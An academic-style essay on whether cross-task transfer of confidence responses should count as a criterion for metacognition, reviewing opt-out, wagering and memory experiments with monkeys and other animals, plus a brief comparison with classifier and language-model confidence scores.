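# Cross-Task Transfer as a Criterion for Metacognition

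## Uncertainty signals, confidence and the transfer test

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student uses it when she doubts her answer to an exam question and leaves the question for later. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*). Researchers have mostly studied metacognition by asking people to report on their own minds. Since the mid-1990s they have also looked for it in animals, which cannot give such reports, and more recently in language models. Behaviour that looks like self-evaluation often has a simpler explanation, and researchers disagree about what evidence would rule that explanation out. One proposed criterion is cross-task transfer, under which a confidence signal counts as metacognition only if it works immediately on tasks for which the subject never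 learned to use it.

### Doing a task and evaluating one's performance

The first-order task is the task itself, such as saying which line is longest or which picture appeared a minute ago. Evaluating one's performance means estimating whether one's answer is right, or will be. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, gives the example of an eye test. A patient who says that one lens makes the world clearer than another is judging her own vision, because the lenses don't change the world.

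Uncertainty comes in at both levels, and the vocabulary invites confusion. Fleming keeps "certainty" for degrees of belief about things in general, and "confidence" for the degree of belief that one's own decision or action is correct. Take an observer who must say whether a tilted bar lies clockwise or counterclockwise of some boundary. Noise leaves her with an imperfect measurement X of the true orientation s, and Bayes' rule turns the measurement into a spread of belief over possible orientations:

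p(s | X) ∝ p(X | s) · p(s)

The width of this spread is her uncertainty about the bar. She answers by adding up the probability on each side of the boundary and picking the side with more. Her confidence is the probability on that side.

An example with invented numbers shows how her confidence can change while the spread of her belief stays the same. Suppose her belief forms a bell curve centred 5° clockwise of the boundary, with a standard deviation of 5°. About 84% of the curve lies on the clockwise side, so her confidence in "clockwise" is 0.84. If the boundary then moves to within 1° of the curve's centre, her confidence drops to 0.58, although her belief about the bar is exactly as spread out as before. Both spread and confidence are still uncertainty signals in the broad sense, which covers any internal quantity that varies with how likely a response is to be wrong.

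Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets four requirements for laboratory studies. Experimenters need a primary behaviour they can score, and its accuracy must vary. They also need a secondary behaviour, such as skipping a question, from which they can infer monitoring, and they must check that it tracks success in the primary one. Several species meet all four requirements, but Hampton notes that this leaves the mechanism open. An animal might rely on public cues (the stimulus, its record with that stimulus, or a visible hesitation), which an outside observer could use equally well to predict its success. Or it might rely on private cues, available only to the subject, such as the strength of a memory. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* treats wavering as an awkward case for this distinction, because an ape feels its own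 wavering and anyone watching can see it.

### Eliciting confidence without speech

The oldest method lets the animal opt out during the trial. In the first animal study, which Hampton describes at length, a dolphin had to press one paddle for a 2,100 Hz tone and another for any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one that used a 1,200 Hz tone. Other experimenters give a small, guaranteed reward for opting out. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, models the choice as one between a fixed amount for opting out and a larger amount for opting in and succeeding. If a correct answer earns R, an error earns nothing and opting out earns r, then opting out gives the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below r/R. With two pellets for a correct answer and one for opting out, that threshold is one half, and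 a time-out after errors raises it.

Opt-out tests have a weakness that Hampton calls response competition. The choice to opt out is offered at the same time as the answers, and the animal can make only one response. If it is not strongly inclined towards any answer, it may opt out by default, and so decline hard trials without having judged them to be hard.

Betting after the answer avoids this. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) had macaques answer and then, before learning whether they were right, bet either a large or a small number of video tokens, which they could later exchange for food. The drawback is that by then the animal can use its own outward behavior during the trial as a cue. Slow answers are more often wrong, so a monkey that bets low after answering slowly will seem to know when it has erred.

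The third method puts the choice before the test. In Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), a monkey saw a picture, waited through a delay, and then either accepted a memory test for a favoured food or took a lesser food for certain. The test pictures appeared only after it had accepted. On some trials the monkey had to take the test, which gave a baseline. If it could tell when it remembered, it should be more accurate on the tests it chose. Because the animal chooses before the answers appear, no answer competes with the choice, and the animal cannot use its hesitation over the answers as a cue. But this method suits only memory. Brown (2015) points out in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* that the difficulty of a perceptual task lies in the display, which an animal cannot judge before seeing it. Even with an early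 choice, the animal could use some public cues, such as the length of the delay.

### The triviality worry

An email filter might estimate the probability that each message is spam and apply the more likely label. A programmer could add a line of code that sends a message to a human whenever neither label's probability reaches 0.7. A message with a 0.55 probability of being spam would then go to a human, while one with a probability of 0.97 would still be labeled spam. The filter would now have a first-order task, an uncertainty signal and an opt-out response, and if its probabilities are accurate enough, it would opt out on the messages it would have misfiled. It would meet all four of Hampton's requirements, yet it seems odd to say that the filter evaluates itself. If this counts as self-evaluation, any classifier that outputs probabilities could evaluate itself with one extra line of code.

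The filter's 0.55 is first an estimate about an email. It is also the probability that the filter's answer is correct, but only because the filter always picks the likelier label. Fleming's account implies that in brains, too, when a choice depends only on a single internal estimate, confidence in the choice is just a mathematical transformation of that estimate. Uncertainty signals of this kind are also very common. On several theories that Fleming reviews, neurons in visual cortex carry information about how uncertain the orientation of a faint bar is, and neurons in auditory cortex do the same for the pitch of a noisy tone. He therefore classes the opt-out task as ambiguous, because an animal could solve it using either uncertainty about the stimulus or confidence in its own decision, and neither behaviour nor neural recordings easily separate the two.

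Measuring the signal better does not resolve the triviality worry. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe how to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question as a measure of its confidence. The discrimination of such confidence values, often expressed as an AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. Their calibration is how closely they match the actual success rate; if it is perfect, answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old. They count such confidence values as implicit indicators of metacognition and compare them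 to the behaviour of rats that wait longer for a reward when their decision was correct. The comparison is fair, but an email filter can also score well on discrimination and calibration, so someone who shares the triviality worry will take the comparison as a reason to doubt that the rats have metacognition.

### An animal that only reads the stimulus

Another example with invented numbers illustrates the worry for animals. An animal sees four lines on a screen, three of them equal in length, and must touch the longest. A correct touch earns two pellets, a wrong one earns nothing, and an opt-out button always gives one pellet. The 100 trials are spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. After long training, the animal follows one rule, which is to opt out when the longest line is less than 5 mm longer than the others.

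| Difference between the two longest lines | Trials | Correct if it answers | Pellets if it answers | Pellets under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 20 | 6 | 12 | 20 (opts out) |
| 3 mm | 20 | 8 | 16 | 20 (opts out) |
| 6 mm | 20 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 mm | 20 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 12 mm | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 136 | 148 |

Without the button, the animal gets 68% of trials right. With it, the animal declines the 40 hardest trials, gets 54 of the remaining 60 right (90%), and earns twelve more pellets. An experimenter would see the animal avoid difficult trials, but it responds only to the lines. An observer could press the button on the same trials by measuring the lines with a ruler. The animal has learned a stimulus-bound association, a link between particular stimuli and a response.

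Researchers can test whether an animal is following the rule within a single task by comparing its accuracy on trials it chose and trials it could not decline. Under the rule, accuracy at any given difference is the same on both, and the rise from 68% to 90% comes entirely from the mix of trials. An animal that could tell how well it had seen a display would do better on the trials it chose, even among displays of equal difficulty. Brown compared the two accuracy curves in her monkeys' first task, which was about size, and found no difference. This is weak evidence either way, because when difficulty depends so heavily on the display, an animal's success may vary little for any other reason.

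Suppose the task changes, so that the screen shows four grey squares of equal size and the animal must touch the brightest. The old rule covers only length. If the animal applies it to the sides of the squares, the difference is always 0 mm, so it opts out every time and earns 100 pellets. If the animal doesn't treat the squares as lines, the rule never applies, so it answers every trial and earns 136 pellets, assuming the new task is as hard as the old one. In both cases it opts out as often on easy trials as on hard ones, so the button earns it no extra pellets. Two of Brown's eight monkeys did decline every trial they could in their first brightness session with the button, though not necessarily for this reason.

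Smith, Redford and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, acknowledge that animals in some experiments were trained for a long time on one kind of stimulus and may have learned only to avoid certain displays. They had their own monkeys multi-task to address this criticism. However, Subias and colleagues note that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own performance, so it is doubtful that using such a cue should automatically disqualify an animal.

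### Transfer tests and their controls

A transfer test checks whether a subject that learned a confidence response on one task uses it well on a new task without further training. The rationale is that self-evaluation, unlike a rule about lines, should not be tied to one kind of stimulus. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) hypothesize that a monkey can learn to use a symbol as a general way to indicate that it is uncertain.

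Brown's transfer test from size to brightness is close to the invented example and shows what the controls involve. Her monkeys first learned the brightness task without an opt-out, until they scored 85% on its easiest level. Between brightness sessions they returned to the size task, with the opt-out, and had to show that they still declined at least 30 percentage points more of the hardest trials than of the easiest. Without this preparation, a failure to transfer would be hard to interpret, since the animal might not have understood the new task or might have forgotten what the button was for. Only then did Brown offer the opt-out with brightness. She analysed only the first of these sessions, because an animal with enough feedback could succeed in later ones by learning a separate rule for brightness.

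These controls are good but incomplete. A session held 180 trials, and 120 of them offered the choice, with food or a time-out after each answer, so an animal could still do some learning within the session. Subias and colleagues describe a remedy used by other experimenters, who hold back all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials so that the animal cannot connect an outcome with a particular display. The preparation is also a problem, because an animal that has practised the brightness task has learned that some displays seldom earn food. It could weigh that low expectation against the sure pellet and opt out sensibly in its first session.

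Hampton's principle is that immediate transfer rules out only the cues that differ between the old and new tasks, so a success rules out more cues when the experimenter changes more of them.

The smallest change is to use new stimuli within the same domain. Hampton suggests moving the dolphin to a higher range, where it would have to distinguish 3,100 Hz from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had tied the third paddle to frequencies just under 2,100 Hz would have to learn by trial and error which frequencies were now risky. Going from line length to brightness is a bigger change, but both tasks are perceptual. A rule about the stimuli, such as "opt out when the things on the screen look nearly alike", would still work.

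Transfer to a new domain, usually from perception to memory, removes the possibility that the animal is judging difficulty from features of the test display. In delayed matching to sample, the standard memory task, the animal sees a picture, waits, and then picks that picture out from several. Brown uses this task because its difficulty depends on what the animal has retained, which the display doesn't reveal. However, slow answers are more often wrong in both domains. Kornell and colleagues moved monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers from perceptual tests to a memory test, and Hampton objects that the monkeys would have kept a habit of betting low after a slow answer. Domain transfer therefore rules out more alternative explanations when the animal must also choose before the test appears.

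The experimenter can also change how the animal expresses its confidence. An animal that learned to bet might, for example, be allowed to ask for a hint before answering. If it asks on the trials where it would have bet low, its uncertainty signal is not tied to one response. This kind of transfer is the hardest to test cleanly, because the animal needs some training to find out what the new response does, and during that training it may also learn when the response is rewarded. In Brown's last experiment, the monkeys saw the familiar opt-out symbol, a thumbs-down, before the memory test instead of during it. This changed the timing of the response, so she didn't have to teach a new one.

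## The argument that self-evaluation must generalize

Anyone who treats the transfer test as a criterion of metacognition has to hold that a subject able to evaluate itself would pass. Written out in steps, the argument for this runs as follows:

1. If a subject evaluates its own performance, it has a signal that indicates how likely it is to succeed, and this signal guides its confidence response.
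2. The signal does not depend on the stimuli of any one task, it means the same thing in different tasks, and the subject can use it for any decision that depends on likely success.
3. A subject with such a signal, having learned a confidence response on one task, will therefore use it well on a new task that it understands, without further training.
4. A subject that has learned only a stimulus-bound association will not.
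5. Immediate transfer therefore separates self-evaluation from stimulus-bound association.

Premise 4 is fairly safe, although an old rule might happen to suit the new display. Premise 2 is much more open to dispute.

There are three reasons behind the argument that self-evaluation must generalize. First, a new task removes the stimuli that the subject could have tied its response to. Second, a signal that works for both dot density and memory strength must be in a format specific to neither. Third, a self-evaluation should serve any decision that depends on likely success, such as declining, betting or looking for more information. How far these reasons support the criterion depends on what "must generalize" means.

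### Evidence of metacognition, or part of what it is

On an evidential interpretation of the conclusion, transfer makes metacognition more likely, but either can occur without the other, as with fever and infection. On a constitutive interpretation, a signal that doesn't transfer isn't metacognition at all. Some abilities do work this way. A child who recites one picture book perfectly but can't make out a word of any other book isn't reading, even when she recites the one she knows.

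The constitutive reading makes transfer necessary for metacognition. Treating every signal that transfers as metacognition would require the further claim that transfer is sufficient.

| Claim | If the signal transfers | If it does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer is evidence | Metacognition is more likely | Metacognition is less likely |
| Transfer is necessary | The question stays open | It is not metacognition |
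| Transfer is sufficient | It is metacognition | The question stays open |

The claims of necessity and sufficiency are about the signal, not the result of any one experiment. An animal with a perfectly general signal might fail a transfer test because it misunderstood the new task or was distracted by a familiar button in an unfamiliar place. So even someone who accepts the constitutive reading has to treat each experiment as evidence about whether the signal would transfer under fair conditions.

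The constitutive reading, on which transfer is necessary for metacognition, is attractive because it would answer the worry that an email filter counts as metacognitive once an extra line of code lets it opt out of classifying a message. The filter's opt-out works only for email, so on this reading it has no metacognition. If transfer is only evidence, the filter might still have a narrow kind of metacognition that covers email, and we would still need an account of what transfer is evidence of.

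### How researchers use transfer

Hampton does not include transfer among his four requirements for metacognitive performance. He writes that the dolphin in the tone experiment "clearly met the criteria for metacognition", although he thinks it may have learned only to avoid certain frequencies. His definition is deliberately broad. A teacher who wants students to study the right chapters may not care whether they choose them by page count or by their failed attempts to recall the material.

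Hampton considers four mechanisms that could produce the behaviour: associations with the environment, associations with the animal's own behaviour, response competition, and introspection, by which he means responding to a private state such as a weak memory. Transfer tests address only the first. Experimenters address the second and third by changing when they offer the choice. Hampton proposes no direct test for introspection and thinks researchers can probably infer it only by ruling out the other mechanisms. He also warns that his list is probably incomplete.

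These controls rule out different explanations, so an experiment can have one and lack another. Hampton notes that a rat experiment by Foote and Crystal made the animals choose before the test but used no new stimuli, so the rats could still have relied on the old ones. The experiment by Kornell and colleagues included a transfer test, but the monkeys could still have relied on how slowly they answered.

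Some researchers would prefer a stricter definition that counts only introspection. Hampton compares this to a dispute over early memory experiments, in which an animal saw a light go on above one of several doors and had to wait before choosing. Some animals solved the problem by keeping their bodies pointed at the right door. In a sense they remembered it, but most memory researchers were looking for a mental representation that would survive if the animal turned around. A definition of metacognition that excluded public cues would be stricter in the same way, but it would still not require the private cue to work on more than one task.

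Other researchers also use transfer to find out what controls a response. *Metacognition as discrimination* (Basile and Hampton, 2014) proposes treating metacognition as a discrimination problem and studying it with the methods psychologists use to measure animals' perception. *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys* (Brown, Templer and Hampton, 2016) describes its transfer tests as a way to determine which type of cues control metacognition, which presupposes that the behaviour is metacognition whatever the tests show. In *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave humans and monkeys a series of very different tasks to explore whether animals avoid difficult trials only because of past rewards and a dislike of certain stimuli. In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) wrote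 that monkeys generalize "at least weakly" to other domains, and he took this to suggest that the processes behind their metacognition are flexible.

Some researchers attribute metacognition without showing any transfer between tasks. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes four macaques that wagered time on their answers in a perceptual task and a memory task. Its evidence for metacognition is that the monkeys' wagers tracked their accuracy better than chance within each task. Subias and colleagues suggest that metacognition in monkeys might be domain-specific, as researchers suspect it is in humans. On the constitutive reading, a metacognitive signal confined to one domain would be a contradiction in terms. None of these researchers states the constitutive reading, and several write in ways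 that conflict with it.

### Taking away the old stimuli

Suppose a monkey has learned to judge whether a box of dots is sparse or dense, and opts out when the density is in the middle. If it also opts out sensibly from the start on a memory test with pictures, what it learned about densities cannot explain this.

Brown draws two predictions from this reasoning. An animal that relies on a private cue such as uncertainty should transfer immediately if the new task produces a similar private state. An animal that relies only on public cues from the old task probably won't succeed at once, because the new task lacks the cues it used to decide.

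The prediction about private cues also assumes that the animal was using such a cue before the task changed. Brown doubts this of her own monkeys, which transferred poorly at first. She suggests that uncertainty may have been present all along but less noticeable than the stimuli, so the monkeys first learned about the stimuli. After several tasks, memorizing a separate set of stimuli for each would have become inefficient, and the uncertainty common to all the tasks would have stood out. If she is right, an animal can have a general private signal and still fail its first transfer test.

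This consideration supports only the evidential reading, because it concerns what else might explain the behaviour and leaves open what self-evaluation is. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks at photographs of trees, testing it with new photographs would help to show whether it had learned something about trees or had memorized the old pictures, whatever one thinks concepts are.

Researchers can also rule out stimulus-bound associations without changing the task, which makes transfer less necessary. Hampton describes an experiment in which monkeys saw lists of four shapes and then had to indicate whether a single shape had been on the list. Like people, they remembered the first and last items best, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. The experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to the four positions at random, and nothing on the test screen revealed a shape's position, so the monkeys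 couldn't have learned which shapes to avoid. If the criterion's only purpose were to exclude such associations, this experiment would serve as well as a transfer test.

### A common format

Suppose the monkey uses the same opt-out button well both when judging the density of dots and when remembering pictures. The strength of its memory for a picture carries no information about how close a box of dots is to the boundary between sparse and dense, nor does a signal about density show whether the monkey remembers a picture. So if one signal guides the button in both tasks, it must leave out anything specific to dots or pictures, and a given level of it must indicate roughly the same thing in both, such as a 60% chance of being right.

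Brown sees two explanations for a monkey that opts out sensibly in both perceptual and memory tasks. Different cues may control the response in different tasks, or a more general "difficulty signal" may control it in all of them. She thinks animals are unlikely to switch cues spontaneously and rapidly in unfamiliar circumstances. This judgment about animal learning is plausible, and it makes immediate transfer some evidence for a general signal.

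But a signal common to different tasks could be expected reward rather than an evaluation of oneself. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think that expected reward explains most of what monkeys do in these experiments. On their account, an animal facing a hard discrimination foresees that neither answer is likely to earn food and that an error will bring a boring time-out, so opting out looks better. An animal could appraise risk this way whether the risk came from similar densities or a faded memory, and presumably also when deciding whether to jump between two branches.

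Carruthers and Williams regard such appraisals as first-order because the appraisals are about actions and outcomes. They take their definition of metacognition from research on humans, where a metacognitive process must be *about* another cognitive process. Controlling that process from a higher level isn't enough. They point out that attention controls perception, yet no one thinks attention is metacognition. They also accept that monkeys make flexible decisions that association alone doesn't explain, so a successful transfer test does not by itself answer their objection.

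The email filter raises a similar problem. Suppose the programmer copies the extra line of code into a second program, which sorts photographs into cats and dogs. If both programs produce accurate probabilities, the 0.7 cut-off will work on photographs without adjustment. A probability is a highly abstract format, with nothing specific to emails or cats. Yet this transfer would hardly persuade someone who doubted that the filter evaluated itself. To show that transfer is sufficient for metacognition, a defender of the criterion needs the further premise that a signal in a common format is about the subject's own performance and not, for instance, about how hard the task is.

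The constitutive reading needs the converse premise, that a signal about one's own performance must be in a common format. Memory is a difficult case for this premise. Hampton sketches three ways in which a monkey might introspectively assess its memory. It might detect that a memory is present without being aware of its content, go by how vividly it can retrieve an image, or try to recall the context in which it saw the picture. None of these would help with judging dots, so a monkey that relied on one of them would fail a transfer test from pictures to density even though it was responding to the state of its own memory.

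A defender of the constitutive reading has to say that this monkey does not evaluate itself. She might argue that it detects a feature of its memory much as the filter detects a feature of an email, and that evaluation begins only when a subject can treat a weak memory as one reason among others to expect failure. This position is coherent and fits the comparison with reading, but it rests on a view of self-evaluation that neither the abstract format nor any number of successful transfers establishes. Hampton, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that metacognition does not apply in all cognitive domains, and he wanted experiments to find out which of its cognitive systems a monkey can monitor.

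### Use in many decisions

A student who thinks she will probably get a question wrong can skip it, refuse to bet on her answer, ask for a hint or go back to the textbook. It would be strange if her judgment helped her skip questions but was useless for everything else. Kornell and colleagues build a similar idea into their definition of metacognition as knowledge that people express both in confidence judgments about what they know and in strategies for learning what they don't. They therefore tested whether monkeys could learn to request hints as well as to bet.

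Hampton gives a reason to expect such versatility. He thinks monitoring probably evolved because it helps animals control their own cognition, and that "idle introspection" would not have been worth the resources it used. An animal that can tell when it is ignorant can look for information, stop an effortful search once it has enough, and keep a memory active when it will need it soon. Englund and Beran's *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take...* mentions other uses. For example, chimpanzees set off early to collect a reward more often when their answer was right.

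Self-evaluation could be useful in many decisions without it being true that self-evaluation cannot exist unless it is used that widely. Beliefs do seem to require wide use. Someone who believes that a shop is shut will stay at home, tell her friend not to go, and look for another shop. If she did only one of these things and seemed baffled by the others, we would doubt that she believed it. By contrast, an approaching object that makes someone blink may affect nothing else she does. If self-evaluation is a belief about oneself, it should be as widely available as other beliefs, and the constitutive reading becomes plausible. It need not be widely available if it is more like a sensation that guides one or two responses.

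Englund and Beran take their definition of introspection from the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who set three conditions: introspection targets current mental states, it represents them, and it lets the system use this information to control its behaviour as it goes along. A system could meet the last condition by using the information in a single kind of decision. Kammerer and Frankish treat flexibility as one dimension on which introspective systems may differ. Their definition does not require a belief, and Englund and Beran think the most basic kind of introspection in animals would resemble a sensation more than a belief.

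Self-evaluation could also be useful for many decisions without being useful for many tasks. A monkey that monitored only its memory could decline memory tests, bet on them and ask for hints about them, and be no better at judging dots. Expecting self-evaluation to serve many decisions is therefore mainly a reason to test whether a signal carries over to a new response. It is a reason to change the first-order task only if we also assume that the same evaluation covers both perception and memory.

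Carruthers and Williams use a similar expectation to argue against metacognition in monkeys. With Nicholson and others, they gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on the ones for animals, and asked them for explicit confidence judgments about the same sort of material. They reasoned that if opting out involves metacognition, the two tasks should share some resources, and people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other. The correlation was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the opt-out task but were worse at judging their confidence.

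Carruthers and Williams conclude that opting out is probably not metacognitive. Unreliable scores on either task can also produce low correlations between people, which weakens this inference. They concede that opting out and explicit judgments might rely on two wholly separate kinds of metacognition, although they see little reason to believe it. They treat this possibility as an empirical question, whereas they could have dismissed it by definition if wide use were part of what metacognition is. A review by Frith and colleagues (2014) distinguishes two systems, one found in many animals and one that is probably unique to humans and controls cognitive processes across several people. On that view, the range of decisions that an evaluation should serve depends on which system produces it.

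### How much a successful transfer is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how transfer can serve as evidence. A monkey has learned to opt out sensibly on one task. Before testing it on a new task, an experimenter assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about how it does this. The monkey may use a private general signal, such as a feeling of uncertainty that can arise in any task (0.3). It may have learned a stimulus-bound association (0.4). Or it may use a public cue that both tasks share, such as the slowness of its own answers (0.3).

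She then estimates how likely immediate transfer would be under each. With a private general signal she puts it at 0.8, because the monkey might still be confused by the new task. With a stimulus-bound association she allows 0.05 for luck. With a shared public cue she puts it at 0.7, since such a cue would keep working for the same reason as a private one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis H after a successful transfer:

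P(H | transfer) = P(transfer | H) · P(H) / P(transfer)

The overall probability of transfer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.47, so the probability of the private general signal given transfer is 0.24/0.47, or about 0.51.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of transfer | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private general signal | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Stimulus-bound association | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
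| Public cue shared across tasks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Success on the transfer test nearly eliminates the stimulus-bound association, lowering its probability from 0.40 to 0.04, but it hardly separates the private signal from the shared public cue. Those two explanations started with equal probabilities and end at 0.51 and 0.45, because success was almost equally likely under both. A second success on the same kind of test, if independent of the first, moves them only to 0.56 and 0.43.

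A test that removes the shared cue distinguishes between the explanations far better. Suppose the monkey has to choose before it sees the memory test, so it can't use slow answers as a cue. The experimenter might put the chance of success at 0.7 if the monkey uses a private signal, 0.1 if it uses the public cue and 0.05 if it relies on a stimulus-bound association. If the monkey succeeds at this after one ordinary transfer, the probability of the private-signal explanation rises from 0.51 to 0.88, and that of the public-cue explanation falls from 0.45 to 0.11.

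The three hypotheses omit the possibility that the monkey monitors only its memory. Suppose the first task was a memory task and the new one uses dots, and the experimenter splits the 0.4 for stimulus-bound association into 0.25 for that hypothesis and 0.15 for a private signal that works only for memory. Transfer has a probability of 0.05 under both, so the other figures stay the same. The probability that the monkey uses some private signal is 0.45 before the test and still 0.38 after a failure, because most of the probability lost by the general signal goes to the memory-only signal. The failure would therefore tell little to someone who counts any response to a private state as metacognition. On the constitutive reading, only the general signal counts, so the probability of metacognition would fall from 0.30 to 0.11.

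## Behavioural transfer experiments with animals

Most animals given transfer tests have been rhesus macaques, and most have passed in some form. But the experiments vary widely in how much the new task differed from the old one and how much the animals could learn during the test. In the longest series, by Brown, transfer emerged slowly, which fits poorly with a criterion that requires immediate transfer.

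### Taking a learned response to a new task

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields took four macaques that had already learned to use an "uncertain" symbol and offered it, without further training, in two other tasks the monkeys knew. One was matching a picture to a sample when mirror images made the choice confusing. The other was discrimination learning, in which a monkey sees a pair of objects, picks one and finds out whether it earns a reward. The first trial with a new pair can only be a guess. Medin (1972) notes of the same kind of task that monkeys cannot get better at first trials, however many pairs they work through, because a first trial only supplies information. From the second trial on, a monkey may know the answer, and the four macaques chose the uncertain symbol significantly less often on those trials.

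This result counts against a rule such as "decline when the choices look alike", since two objects look no more alike on the first trial than on the second. It doesn't exclude a rule about novelty, because the objects are new on a first trial, and an observer who had kept a record could have identified those trials as easily as the monkeys did. The monkeys also had a history with both tasks, so they could have learned which kinds of trial seldom earned a reward, even though they had not used the symbol there.

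Kornell and colleagues took monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and let them bet in a new perceptual task and in a test of working memory. In the memory test, the monkey saw a series of pictures, then nine pictures at once, and had to touch the one that had been in the series. It then chose between two bets. The risky bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while the safe bet won one token either way. If p is the monkey's chance of being right, the risky bet yields 3p − 3(1 − p) tokens on average, so it beats the safe one only when p is above two thirds. The monkeys transferred their betting immediately, and they took the risky bet more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

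Hampton suspected that the monkeys had a habit of betting low after a slow answer. They may also have relied on how the pictures looked, since Ferrigno (2019) found that monkeys' confidence judgments depend partly on salient perceptual features.

In a second experiment by Kornell and colleagues, macaques learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. The experiment did not test transfer, because requesting hints was a newly learned skill, but it shows that macaques can act on their ignorance in more than one way.

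Templer and Hampton (2012), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, kept the task the same and changed how well the monkeys could remember. Six monkeys had to remember which of four locations they had seen marked before a delay. They were more accurate when they could decline the test than when they could not. Templer and Hampton then introduced two conditions that weakened memory and one that strengthened it in a novel way. The monkeys used the decline response appropriately in all three. If they had declined only because something about the test was unfamiliar, they would have declined more often in all three conditions, including the one that strengthened memory.

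Templer and Hampton conclude that the monkeys privately assessed their memory. That seems reasonable, but a signal that covered only memory for locations would have been enough to produce their results. In the experiment by Kornell and colleagues, the monkeys' betting spanned perception and memory, but a public cue could have guided it. Neither experiment on its own shows a signal that is both private and general.

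### Learning during the test

Couchman and colleagues deferred feedback to keep the humans and monkeys in their study from learning during each new task. They delivered the rewards and time-outs for a block of trials together at the end of the block, in a rearranged order. A monkey that gave three right answers and one wrong one would receive three rewards and one time-out, but not in the order of its answers.

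Both species still declined the most difficult trials. They seem unlikely to have learned to do so within the new task, although a monkey could have carried over expectations about reward from earlier tasks. Couchman and colleagues suggest that the animals may have been monitoring their own cognition, and add that this need not involve full self-awareness.

Smith and colleagues mixed four tasks at random in their multi-tasking experiment, so that the task could change from one trial to the next. Four of their five macaques still opted out adaptively. Subias and colleagues recommend switching between tasks within a session to tell a flexible strategy from a set of specific ones. Mixing the tasks makes separate rules harder to use, but an animal could still have learned one rule per task. Medin describes a classic experiment by Harry Harlow in which monkeys worked through 344 discrimination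 problems. Those monkeys did not have to keep all the problems in mind at once, but four rules would not obviously be too many for a macaque. The multi-tasking experiment therefore shows that monkeys can use one response across four tasks at a time. To show transfer, Smith and colleagues would have needed to introduce a fifth task without warning.

### Five transfers in a row

Brown put the same group of monkeys through five successive transfer tests, which makes it possible to see whether transfer changes with experience. She began with twelve male macaques. In the first task, a monkey had to find a circle of a fixed size among three others that were all larger or all smaller. The task had five levels of difficulty. At the hardest, all four circles were the same size and the computer picked the right answer arbitrarily, so the monkey could only guess.

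The monkeys then practised with the opt-out. To continue in the experiment, they had to decline the hardest trials at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. When a monkey used the opt-out poorly, Brown lengthened the time-out after errors, sometimes to as much as four minutes. Eight of the twelve monkeys met the standard.

The table shows results from the first session with the opt-out in each new task. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below .05. The last column compares accuracy on tests the monkeys chose to take with accuracy on tests they could not decline.

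| New task | Monkeys | Opting out varied with difficulty | Hardest trials differed from easiest | Accuracy differed between chosen and compulsory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | p = .08 | p = .13 | p = .09 |
| Arc length | 7 | p = .06 | p < .05 | p = .22 |
| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | p < .05 | p < .05 | p < .05 |
| Memory, choice during the test | 7 | p < .01 | p < .01 | p = .06 |
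| Memory, choice before the test | 6 | p < .01 | p = .06 | p = .12 |

The monkeys failed the first transfer as a group. They declined 69% of the brightness trials on which they had the option, compared with 40% at the end of their size training. Five of the eight declined more of the hardest trials than of the easiest, and Brown thought several had transferred well. Two others declined every trial they could. If these two are excluded, the relation between difficulty and opting out becomes significant. Excluding animals after seeing the results is usually a bad idea, but a monkey that always opts out doesn't show whether it can tell hard trials from easy ones. The first transfer was therefore closer to ambiguous than to a clear failure.

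The monkeys showed partial transfer in the arc-length test and passed on all three measures in the rotation test. Brown and colleagues report the same order of results in their journal article, with a trend towards transfer in the first two tests and reliable transfer in the third.

The evidence that the monkeys improved steadily across tasks is weaker than the evidence that they eventually succeeded. The p-values for the effect of difficulty went from .08 to .06 to below .05, which is a small change in groups of seven or eight animals, and Brown did not test whether the monkeys had improved from one task to the next. All of them took the tasks in the same order, so rotation may have been an easier task to transfer to. She had also made opting out more laborious for one monkey that declined every trial in the arc task, by increasing the number of touches it needed to earn its guaranteed pellet.

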